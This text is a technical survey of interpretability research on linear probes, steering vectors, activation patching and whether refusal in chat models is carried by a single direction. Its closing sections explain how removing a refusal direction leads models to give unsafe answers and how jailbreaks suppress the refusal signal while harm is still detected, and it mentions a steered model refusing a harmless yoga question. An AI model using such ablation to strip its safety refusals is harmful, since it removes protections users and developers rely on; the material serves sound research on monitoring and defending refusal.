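A direction can represent the right concept and still have little effect, because the rest of the network barely responds to changes along it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small push $v$ into three factors. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the score of every word. Let $r$ be 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The total probability of the concept's words then changes by approximately:

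$$\Delta \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\;\, \sigma_p(r)\;\, \text{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation are computed over the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its current probability. The factor $\sigma_p(Jv)$, which Shafran and Geva call capacity, measures whether the push changes the output at all. Responsiveness, $\sigma_p(r)$, depends on how likely the concept's words already are. If their total probability is $q$, it equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 when $q$ is 0.5 but 0.03 when $q$ is 0.001. Alignment, the correlation, measures whether the push favors the concept's words over others. Because the factors are multiplied together, steering fails if any one of them is very low.

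Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The output was sensitive mainly to a few dozen directions at a time, about 1% of the activation's dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. When they restricted probes to the 128 directions with the highest capacity, the median steering score rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes had evidently relied partly on directions with little effect on the output. But the restricted probes often steered only about as well as a plain difference of means, so the method may offer little to someone who already has one.

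A single direction can also mix features the model uses with features it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B using the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. The model was told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the learned directions by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 directions were in the top 100 of both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

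They then removed different sets of directions and counted how many of the model's answers changed:

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 16 directions ranked highly on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random directions | 0.8% |
| 16 chosen by both alignment and activity | 17.6% |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |

Removing a larger set of 54 directions shared by the two rankings changed 27% of answers. The study's title suggests a wider gap than these results, since removing the probe's direction changed almost a fifth of the answers. Alignment alone was a poor guide to which features mattered, largely because it doesn't reflect whether a feature is active. Once Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, 16 directions had nearly the same effect as the whole probe. The experiment covered only one model and one layer.

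### Readable before it affects the output

If later layers have to learn to use a direction, there may be a period in training when a probe can read a concept but steering doesn't work yet. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for such a period in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four types of controlled task. Even at the earliest point, 1,000 steps in, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size, meaning they had at least a 99% chance of scoring a random positive example above a random negative one.

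Adding the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. It lowered the correct answer's score in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and raised it in one. With a cutoff of two standard deviations, about two of the 48 results would look significant by chance, so the one increase is weak evidence of a real effect.

Early in training, the larger models may not have learned to use the information. The 12-billion-parameter model's answers were barely better than guessing at first, with an AUROC of 0.52. By the end of training, their AUROC was 0.91, so the model was using information about the answer somewhere, but steering along the probe's direction still had no effect. Xun tested only the probe's direction, at one layer per test. A difference of means could have worked where the probe failed, as the two-coordinate example shows. A different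 layer could also have worked. Stronger pushes along the same direction didn't help. Repeating the experiment on two OLMo-2 models gave a weaker version of the same pattern.

### Other copies of the information

Ablation can fail because the model has the same information elsewhere. If a network stores a concept along two directions and later layers respond to whichever projection is larger, removing either direction doesn't change the behavior.

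Elazar and colleagues needed 18 rounds of removal before linear classifiers could no longer detect the start of a phrase, but the number of rounds can overstate how many copies of the information there are. In the two-coordinate example, the classes differ along only one direction. Yet if we remove the probe's direction, $(1, -0.9)$, a new classifier trained on what is left has an error rate of 40%, still better than the 50% expected by chance. If we remove the difference of means instead, the two averages coincide and no linear classifier can do better than chance. A failed ablation along a probe's direction may therefore mean only that some of the original difference was still there.

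Making the average activations for two classes equal doesn't remove all the information about a concept either. Fel and colleagues trained an image model to tell land birds from water birds while LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, made the average activations for land and water backgrounds equal at one layer. A new linear probe at that layer then had an AUROC of only 0.59, close to guessing, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes could read the background again no more than two layers later.

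The square of black and white discs in the Othello example shows how this is possible. Both colors had the same average position, the center of the square, but the product of a disc's two coordinates was positive for black and negative for white. A later layer can compute such a product and store it along a direction.

Fel and colleagues' model kept training with the erasure in place, so training could reorganize the information. A model edited only after training may have a weaker nonlinear copy, or none that it uses. Still, a linear probe's failure right after an ablation doesn't show that the information is gone, and testing later layers as well is a better check.

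### The wrong layer or position

Information can be readable somewhere in a model before the model starts using it there, or after it has finished. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both in a vision transformer trained to count up to ten squares and rectangles. The model splits an image into patches, processes each patch as a token, and makes its prediction from one additional token, CLS. They used linear probes to read the total count from individual tokens, and copied whole activations between images with different counts.

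| Token | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| A patch containing an object | Count hard to read, but patching changes the prediction | Count readable with over 90% accuracy, but patching has no effect |
| CLS | Count readable with about 90% accuracy, but patching has no effect | Patching changes the prediction |

Huang and Chang took an image with two objects and removed one. They then copied the middle-layer activations of the remaining object's patches from the original image into the edited one. The prediction changed from 1 to 2 even though the object was identical in both images, so its activations must have contained something about the rest of the image.

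Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention gathers the count from the object patches into the CLS token in the middle layers, and keeps updating that token even after a probe can read the count there. Later updates would then overwrite an early change to CLS. By the final layers, the model no longer reads from the object patches, so changing them that late would not affect its output.

The probes' low accuracy on the middle layers is weaker evidence, because a better probe might have found more. Each probe had to distinguish ten counts after training on about 750 images, with 768 numbers per activation, while the patching example only required telling one object from two. Huang and Chang also replaced entire activations, so their results show where the model used information, but not that it used a single direction.

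In language models too, the effect of adding a direction depends on where in the text it is added. Shafran and Geva gave models the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and estimated the effect of adding a "green" direction at each word. The output was most sensitive to changes at the last word, but the most effective change there was poorly aligned with the "green" direction. Adding the direction seven positions earlier, at the word "green", had an estimated 3.2 times as much effect on the probability that the model would output "green".

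### Directions that do more than one job

Sometimes an edit clearly affects the model but does as much harm as good. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes on medical exam questions. The model answered each question ten times with written reasoning. Liu classified its wrong attempts as "overthinking" if it answered the same question correctly at least six times.

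Liu's probe distinguished overthinking from other mistakes with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% from always choosing the more common type. Another probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering, varying the direction, layer and strength, on up to 1,273 test questions, but none reliably improved accuracy. The probe's confidence on a question had no relationship with whether steering helped (correlation −0.002).

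The edits did affect the model's output, changing 38% to 56% of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined more closely. When one method pushed activations along the general direction from wrong answers toward right ones, accuracy fell by 12.1 points.

Liu attributes this failure to overlap between the overthinking direction and computation the model needs to answer correctly. By Liu's measure, 88% of the direction was shared with other kinds of mistake. Some overlap is inevitable, because each direction comes from comparing a type of mistake with correct answers. But the difference between overthinking and factual mistakes, which doesn't involve correct answers, had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the general correctness direction. The refusal direction was almost perpendicular to both.

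Removing the overthinking direction at layer 16 fixed 131 answers and broke 177, a net loss of 3.6 points. Removing ten random directions, one at a time, gave an average gain of 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 1.8, so the loss was about two standard deviations below that average. A version that partly corrected for correlated noise lost 2.1 points, which could be chance. If the loss is real, the model was using something along the direction. The direction may overlap with a separate computation, or it may itself be part of correct reasoning. Liu's experiments can't show which explanation is right.

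A direction may also fail because it was taken too late in the response. Liu took most of the directions from the end of finished responses, and a direction that describes a completed mistake may not be the right one for preventing it. A probe on the last word of the prompt was only 54.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, so the signal develops mostly as the model reasons. However, directions taken from the end of the prompt didn't help either.

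The same activations were still useful for monitoring. Another probe estimated whether a finished answer was correct, with a modest AUROC of 0.61 on the test questions. Keeping only the 60% of answers it scored highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%.

### Was it just a bad edit?

When an intervention fails, a better one might still have worked. In their study of written reasoning, Han and colleagues therefore required their steering method to pass a check before they tested whether their probe's direction controlled the model's decision. Pushing the activation toward a different candidate at the position where the model writes its final answer should change that answer. A push 40% as long as the activation itself changed none of 400 answers.

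Han and colleagues' method failed to change the answer even where the model was writing it, so the test couldn't show whether the model used the direction earlier. Their code was working, since the same method changed the next word in 20 of 400 cases elsewhere in the reasoning. They called the test uninterpretable and drew no conclusion from it.

They then tried a much larger edit at the same layer, replacing the whole activation just before the model named one candidate with the activation from just before it named another. The model named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. So activations at that layer could control the next name. This is weak evidence about any single direction, because the whole activation contains everything the model needs to produce the next word. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, but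 the test was exploratory and can't rule out that the replaced activation mattered for the answer.

Liu's study included a similar check, in which the same code successfully steered refusal. A programming error is therefore unlikely, but the strength, layer or timing could still have been wrong for medical reasoning. A small nonlinear network trained to correct the activations improved accuracy by 2.8 points, so editing activations can remove at least some of the mistakes, even though none of the fixed linear edits worked.

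A single direction can fail even at the right location. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) tested linear directions at a location that an earlier intervention had shown to matter. Stronger steering had steadily larger effects, but never large enough to produce the intended behavior. Such a result is more informative than no effect, because it shows that the edit reached something the model uses. When steering has no effect at all, the most useful next test is to replace the whole activation at the same location. If that also fails, the layer or position is probably wrong. If it works, the problem is more likely to be the direction or the steering strength.

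## If a direction changes behavior, is it the one the model uses?

A successful intervention is better evidence than an accurate probe, because it shows that changing the activation changes the output. But it doesn't show that the model itself produces the behavior along that direction. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If replacing an activation makes a model refuse, the edit causes refusal on the prompts tested, but it may not copy the model's own way of refusing or work against a new jailbreak. Several explanations may fit the same results, and repeating the same kind of experiment won't show which is right. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetized, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

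### The right output by the wrong route

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a network small enough to show how an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. It has one input $x$, three hidden neurons and one output $y$:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and only the third neuron passes the input to the output. The first neuron also copies the input but has no connection to the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second has a strong connection to the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

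Suppose the input is 1 and we want the network to behave as if it were 5. Copying the third neuron from a run on 5 changes the activation from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(1, 0, 5)$, and the output becomes 5. Now leave the third neuron alone and patch along an equal mixture of the other two, $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2},\, 0)$. The two runs' projections on $v$ differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, entirely because of the first neuron. The patch multiplies this difference by $v$ and adds the result, $(2, 2, 0)$:

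$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), \qquad y = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$$

The output is again exactly right, even though the third neuron still holds 1. The disconnected neuron supplied the information, and the dormant neuron passed it to the output. Changing the disconnected neuron alone never affects the output, and patching the dormant neuron alone only replaces a zero with another zero. No information takes this route when the network runs normally.

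### Learning which direction to patch

An optimizer might find such a mixture, even though few researchers would choose it by hand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the directions that make patching succeed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies this as a "what-then-where" method, because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then searches the activations for its variables.

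One of their examples is a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. The proposed algorithm stores each input as a variable and then checks whether both are 1. The network's two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "yes" if the neurons add up to more than 1.8. For the inputs $(0, 1)$ they hold $(-0.34, 0.94)$, so the answer is "no". If we replace the algorithm's first variable with its value from a run on $(1, 1)$, the answer should become "yes". But copying the first neuron from that run gives $(0.60, 0.94)$, which adds up to 1.54, so the network still answers "no". If we undo the rotation first, each coordinate equals one input. Copying the first coordinate and rotating back gives a total of 1.88, and the network answers "yes".

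In a real network nobody knows the rotation, so the method learns it by gradient descent. It takes many pairs of inputs, patches the activation of one with the other, and adjusts the rotation $R$ to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's:

$$h' = h + R^{\top} D R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h)$$

The matrix $D$ has a 1 on its diagonal for each coordinate to copy and zeros elsewhere. If $D$ has a single 1, the intervention is the same as patching along one direction. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patches after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

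Geiger and colleagues reached 100% for a small network that compared two pairs of items and decided whether both pairs matched or both differed. They also reached 100% for a language model that judged whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Further analysis showed that, despite the perfect score, the part of the activation they had found in the language model stored the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

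Makelov and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave some milk to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this record to pick the other name. The multilayer perceptron in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

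Makelov and colleagues trained one direction inside that perceptron and another in the residual stream just after it. They patched each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model choose the wrong name. In the table, a 100% reduction means the model's average preference for the right name (in log odds) is zero. The "connected part" of a direction is what remains after removing whatever has no effect on the perceptron's output, or on the main name-picking heads.

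| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole perceptron activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

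The perceptron direction had a substantial effect, but removing its disconnected part eliminated most of that effect, and patching the whole perceptron slightly strengthened the right answer. The three-neuron network showed the same pattern. Such directions are easy to find because the perceptron reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation can't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the perceptron's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the perceptron had learned.

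The evidence for the residual stream direction is much stronger and doesn't come from patching alone. The heads in layers 7 and 8 write to this direction. The direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, where information from earlier layers can't bypass the patch, and then checking which components write to and read from them.

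### The reply from the method's inventors

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The reply's seven authors include all five inventors of distributed alignment search. They point out that the third neuron, which plainly carries the signal, fails the same test. The neuron's direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. Part of it lies along $(0, -1, 2)$, where changes cancel out and have no effect on the output. Patching with the remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 rather than 5, which is 20% of the neuron's original effect.

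That calculation assumes we don't rescale the remainder to length 1. If we rescale it, the patch has its full effect and the third neuron passes. But the misleading mixture then passes too, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same direction. Without rescaling, the mixture keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third neuron does. So in this network, the test can't distinguish the third neuron from the mixture, with or without rescaling.

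Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that rotating the coordinates of the three hidden neurons makes the mixture look like the natural carrier of the signal and the third neuron look like part of a mixture. In their argument about real models, they therefore assume that perceptrons and attention heads are natural units, so an explanation shouldn't freely mix their activations.

Wu and colleagues think the effects reflect how a network arranges information. Inputs naturally cause variation along directions that later layers ignore, so a learned direction will usually include some of that variation. They also question the evidence from GPT-2. They consider a direction that switches 4.2% of answers a failed search, and they note that a large percentage reduction in the right name's log-odds advantage can be trivial. If the name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, that advantage halves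 but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that moves the log odds halfway matters even if it can't switch the answer alone.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the perceptron takes part in the task. It might contain two directions that both carry the position of the name but cancel each other out, so that patching one would stop them from canceling. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they find it unlikely because a similar pair should exist in almost any perceptron between two components that exchange information. The result with random weights supports them. Wu and colleagues may be right that a direction that exists whatever the perceptron has learned is a fact about geometry, but it isn't evidence that the perceptron learned to do the task.

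### When a part does more than the whole

In the table, the learned residual stream direction had a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source activation and the original one, and let $w$ record how sensitive the output is to each coordinate. To first order, which means ignoring the curvature of the network's response, copying the whole activation changes the output by $w \cdot \Delta$. Copying only the projection on a direction $d$ changes it by $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are perpendicular and span the whole space, these effects add up:

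$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot d_i)(d_i \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta$$

The three-neuron network is linear, so the contributions of its perpendicular directions add up exactly to the total change in output. Changing the input from 1 to 5 should raise the output by 4. The third neuron's direction and the misleading mixture each contribute 4, and the remaining perpendicular direction, $(1/\sqrt{2},\, -1/\sqrt{2},\, 0)$, contributes −4. When we copy the whole activation, this −4 cancels the mixture's contribution, and the output rises by 4.

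Patching along one direction can also have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so the whole effect is 1. Patching along the direction halfway between them, $(0.92, 0.38)$, has an effect of 1.21, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. The first patch moves the activation by $(0.85, 0.35)$, which leaves out a little of the change that the new input caused and adds some movement along the second coordinate, which the new input did not change.

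In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's main examples, a small Qwen model judged a movie review. A direction learned at the last activation before the output had 2.98 times the effect of copying that whole activation. To first order, the rest of the activation must then push back by about two times the whole effect. If $w$ points the same way for every pair of inputs, the largest possible ratio depends only on the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and the average $\Delta$:

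$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{whole effect}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. So a learned direction can have a very large effect without isolating the concept any better than a weaker direction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the training objective. Distributed alignment search usually minimizes cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so it rewards overshooting. To test this explanation, they kept the data and starting directions the same and changed only the objective, to a squared error that was smallest when the patch had the same effect as changing the whole input. Copying the whole last activation has exactly this effect.

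The experiment covered 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. With cross-entropy, the learned direction's effect exceeded the whole effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median ratio of the two effects ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 depending on the model. With squared error, the learned direction's effect was typically within 3% of the whole effect.

Inside six models with up to a billion parameters, the cross-entropy direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 of these, copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when copied together with one other part of the sentence. The direction's effects there were mostly small, but a few were large. Much of the excess came from changes in how strongly later positions attended to the patched one. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze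 the attention weights at their original values, 58% of the total excess disappeared, while copying whole activations kept 90% of its effect.

Using a squared error to match the effect of the whole activation at each location again removed most of the excess. The difference of means, which isn't trained on the output, also came close, with 88% of the whole activation's total effect. That is reassuring for the many studies that use it, but these experiments copied activations between runs. In steering, the researcher chooses the multiplier, so there is no natural size to compare the effect with.

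Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check to report with any learned direction:

1. Copy the whole activation at the same location, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger effect as the reference.
2. Report the learned effect divided by the reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the objective and don't count it as extra evidence about the location.
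3. If the reference shows no effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses that location.

They also recommend freezing attention each time to see how much of the learned effect depends on it. The check takes at most five model runs per test pair.

The check would have flagged the perceptron direction in GPT-2, where copying the whole activation didn't work. But it would pass the misleading mixture in the three-neuron network, because the mixture's effect exactly equals that of copying the whole activation. It would also flag the residual stream direction for having a larger effect than the whole activation, although that direction has good independent support. The check therefore measures how much of an effect the network produces by itself, but it can't identify the direction the network uses.

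### Different directions with similar effects

In the three-neuron network, we can add any multiple of $(1, 0, 0)$ to a steering vector without changing the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this argument to language models. If the matrix $J$ converts a small change in the activation into changes in the word scores, and $J v_0 = 0$, then:

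$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

Infinitely many vectors would then steer the model identically, and no experiment on the output could pick out the right one.

The algebra is correct, but it's less clear that a language model has such a $v_0$. The matrix has a row for every word in the vocabulary, many more than it has columns, so there may be no direction that it maps to zero. The matrix also changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect in one context may have one in another.

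Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated that 86% to 94% of the dimensions in a Qwen and a Llama model have no effect on the output. But they measured which dimensions the activations vary along, not which ones can be changed without affecting the output. In the three-neuron network, for example, their method would label the dormant neuron as having no effect because it never varies, even though the output is most sensitive to it.

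In their main experiments, they steered both models toward five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, and scored the text with classifiers. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They also compared the difference of means with a second vector, the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were about 123 degrees apart and the scores differed by 0.19.

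These results don't show that the vectors are equivalent, because two vectors that barely affect a score will also produce similar scores. Each comparison therefore needs the score of the unsteered text as a baseline. In another test, on prompts like those used to build the vector, the perpendicular addition changed the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.

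The word scores are the most direct evidence. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector shifted them 54% to 105% as much as steering did. The study emphasizes that replacing the steering vector with a random one shifted them even more. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length moves the activation about 1.41 times as far as adding the perpendicular one. That difference alone would make the shift from adding 0.71 times the shift from replacing, and Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73.

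The experiments therefore support the weaker conclusion that quite different vectors can get similar scores on a coarse measure of behavior. That still makes it hard to justify calling any one of them *the* formality direction. Researchers can also control refusal along many different directions. A finer measure, such as the full set of word scores or the effect on unrelated behaviors, would rule out some of these directions.

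### Any network can match any algorithm

All the searches so far used straight directions. In its general form, distributed alignment search can replace the rotation with any invertible function, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes. This seems like an improvement, since a network might store some variables along curves. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the function, the method can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The proof makes five assumptions:

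- **Countable inputs.** One could list all possible inputs, as one can with pieces of text.
- **No lost information.** Two different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer.
- **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- **Correct answers.** The network solves the task.

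The first four are plausible for language models, at least approximately. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly loses no information, if we ignore rounding.

Roughly, the proof works because an unrestricted function can act as a lookup table, regardless of how the network itself solves the task. Suppose the algorithm has one variable for the order of the names in the sentence about Mary and John. Since every sentence has its own activation, the function can identify the sentence and write the order of its names into a coordinate. The researcher then replaces that coordinate with its value from another sentence. The original sentence and the new order together determine the algorithm's answer, so the function, run in reverse, can return an activation that leads to that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

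A proof that such a function exists doesn't mean that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested this. They trained a small invertible neural network to serve as the function for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the Mary-and-John task. For models with random weights, which can't do the task, the match was nearly perfect at every size. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The function had presumably learned to do the task itself, much as a powerful probe can memorize its labels.

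Linear maps, by contrast, scored higher as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, and approached a perfect match only near the end of training. In a small network trained to compare pairs of items, linear maps worked well in early layers and badly in the third, which seemed to show where the network kept its variables. But the nonlinear function matched almost perfectly in every layer.

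In practice, a nonlinear function can still fail to produce a good match. In the same small network, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that copies the first item and computes the answer from it, and the match stayed near 50% even with the nonlinear function. They think their function was too small to use the information. If so, the match depends on the size of the function as well as on the network and the algorithm.

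Sutter and colleagues call this problem the nonlinear representation dilemma. A perfect score is uninformative if researchers allow any function, but allowing only linear functions may miss variables that the network stores in another form. Researchers then can't tell a wrong algorithm from a nonlinear encoding. They also can't use the scores to decide which functions to allow, because a more flexible function can always match at least as well. Linearity is therefore an assumption about how networks store information, and it needs support from outside the method.

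A practical reason to prefer linear maps is that they have less capacity to solve the task themselves. They match untrained models poorly, which suggests that a high linear score depends on something the model has learned. But a linear map isn't necessarily the right one. The misleading mixture in the three-neuron network is linear, and so are the directions whose effects Tanyel and Ayvaz found to be inflated.

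## Is refusal a single direction?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests that could cause harm. Refusal is the best-known example of a behavior that researchers have traced to one direction, and the claim has drawn unusually close scrutiny. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the claim in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

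### The original experiments

For each model, Arditi and colleagues compared activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed the difference between the two mean activations at many points in the model, then used separate instructions to choose the best of the resulting vectors. The chosen vector had to cause refusals when added, prevent them when removed, and otherwise change the model's behavior as little as possible.

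Arditi and colleagues then tested the direction on new requests. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction made refusals much rarer and led the models to produce unsafe responses. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. When asked about the benefits of yoga, for example, a Gemma model replied that the information could be dangerous. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used a second model to check whether the response was harmful.

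"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. In all 13 models, removing it reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. "Necessary" applies only to harmful requests like those in the test, and "sufficient" means that this vector can cause refusals, though other vectors might do the same. The models also refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference of means could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two.

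In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues found that models refuse some requests even before safety training, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in these earlier versions. Safety training may therefore strengthen a direction the model had already learned from ordinary text.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

To separate harmfulness from refusal, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares cases where a model accepted harmful instructions or refused harmless ones with cases it handled correctly.

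At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted had activations close to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, their activations were closer to those of harmless requests that the model accepted. The activations therefore grouped by harmfulness at the first position and by whether the model refused at the second.

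A difference of means at each position gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either one could make the model refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have different effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Their conference slides give two examples:

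| Request | No steering | Changing harmfulness | Adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but it doesn't show that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged. The harmfulness direction changed the answer as expected if it represented harm. The refusal direction didn't change the answer about the cake, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the model still classified the request as harmless. But the bomb example suggests that the refusal direction simply makes the word "No" more likely, and "No" was already the right answer for the cake.

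The distinction helps explain some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that some of them weakened the refusal signal while the activations still indicated a harmful request. A monitor can use the remaining harmfulness signal to detect these jailbreaks. On jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, a classifier based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that recognizing harm leads more reliably to refusal.

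### Cones of refusal directions

A separate challenge came from *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, in which Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for other directions that control refusal. They trained each direction so that adding more of it would make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it would stop refusals of harmful requests without changing the responses to harmless ones.

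Removing the trained directions did less damage to other abilities than removing the difference of means. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the difference of means lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the trained direction lowered it only to 51.4. The difference of means evidently contained something besides refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They described these regions as cones. Start with perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ and take every combination whose weights are zero or positive, leaving out the one where all are zero:

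$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

If $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the cone contains $(0.6, 0.8)$ but not $(0.6, -0.8)$. A two-dimensional subspace would contain both. Excluding negative coefficients makes sense because subtracting a refusal direction should make refusal less likely.

They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and removed each one in turn. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

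A cone of directions that cause refusal does not by itself show that more than one quantity controls refusal. Suppose the rest of the network responds only to the sum of two coordinates. Adding $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ raises that sum by 1, as does any mixture of the two whose weights add up to 1. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, but they all cause refusal by raising the same sum.

### Does independence mean separate mechanisms?

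Wollschläger and colleagues also asked whether different refusal directions work independently. Perpendicular directions might seem to guarantee this. If $r \cdot v = 0$, removing $v$ leaves the projection on $r$ unchanged:

$$r \cdot \big(h - (h \cdot v)\,v\big) = r \cdot h$$

But this holds only at the point of the edit. Later layers compute their updates from the edited activation, so they may write less along $r$ than before. In experiments by Wollschläger and colleagues, removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

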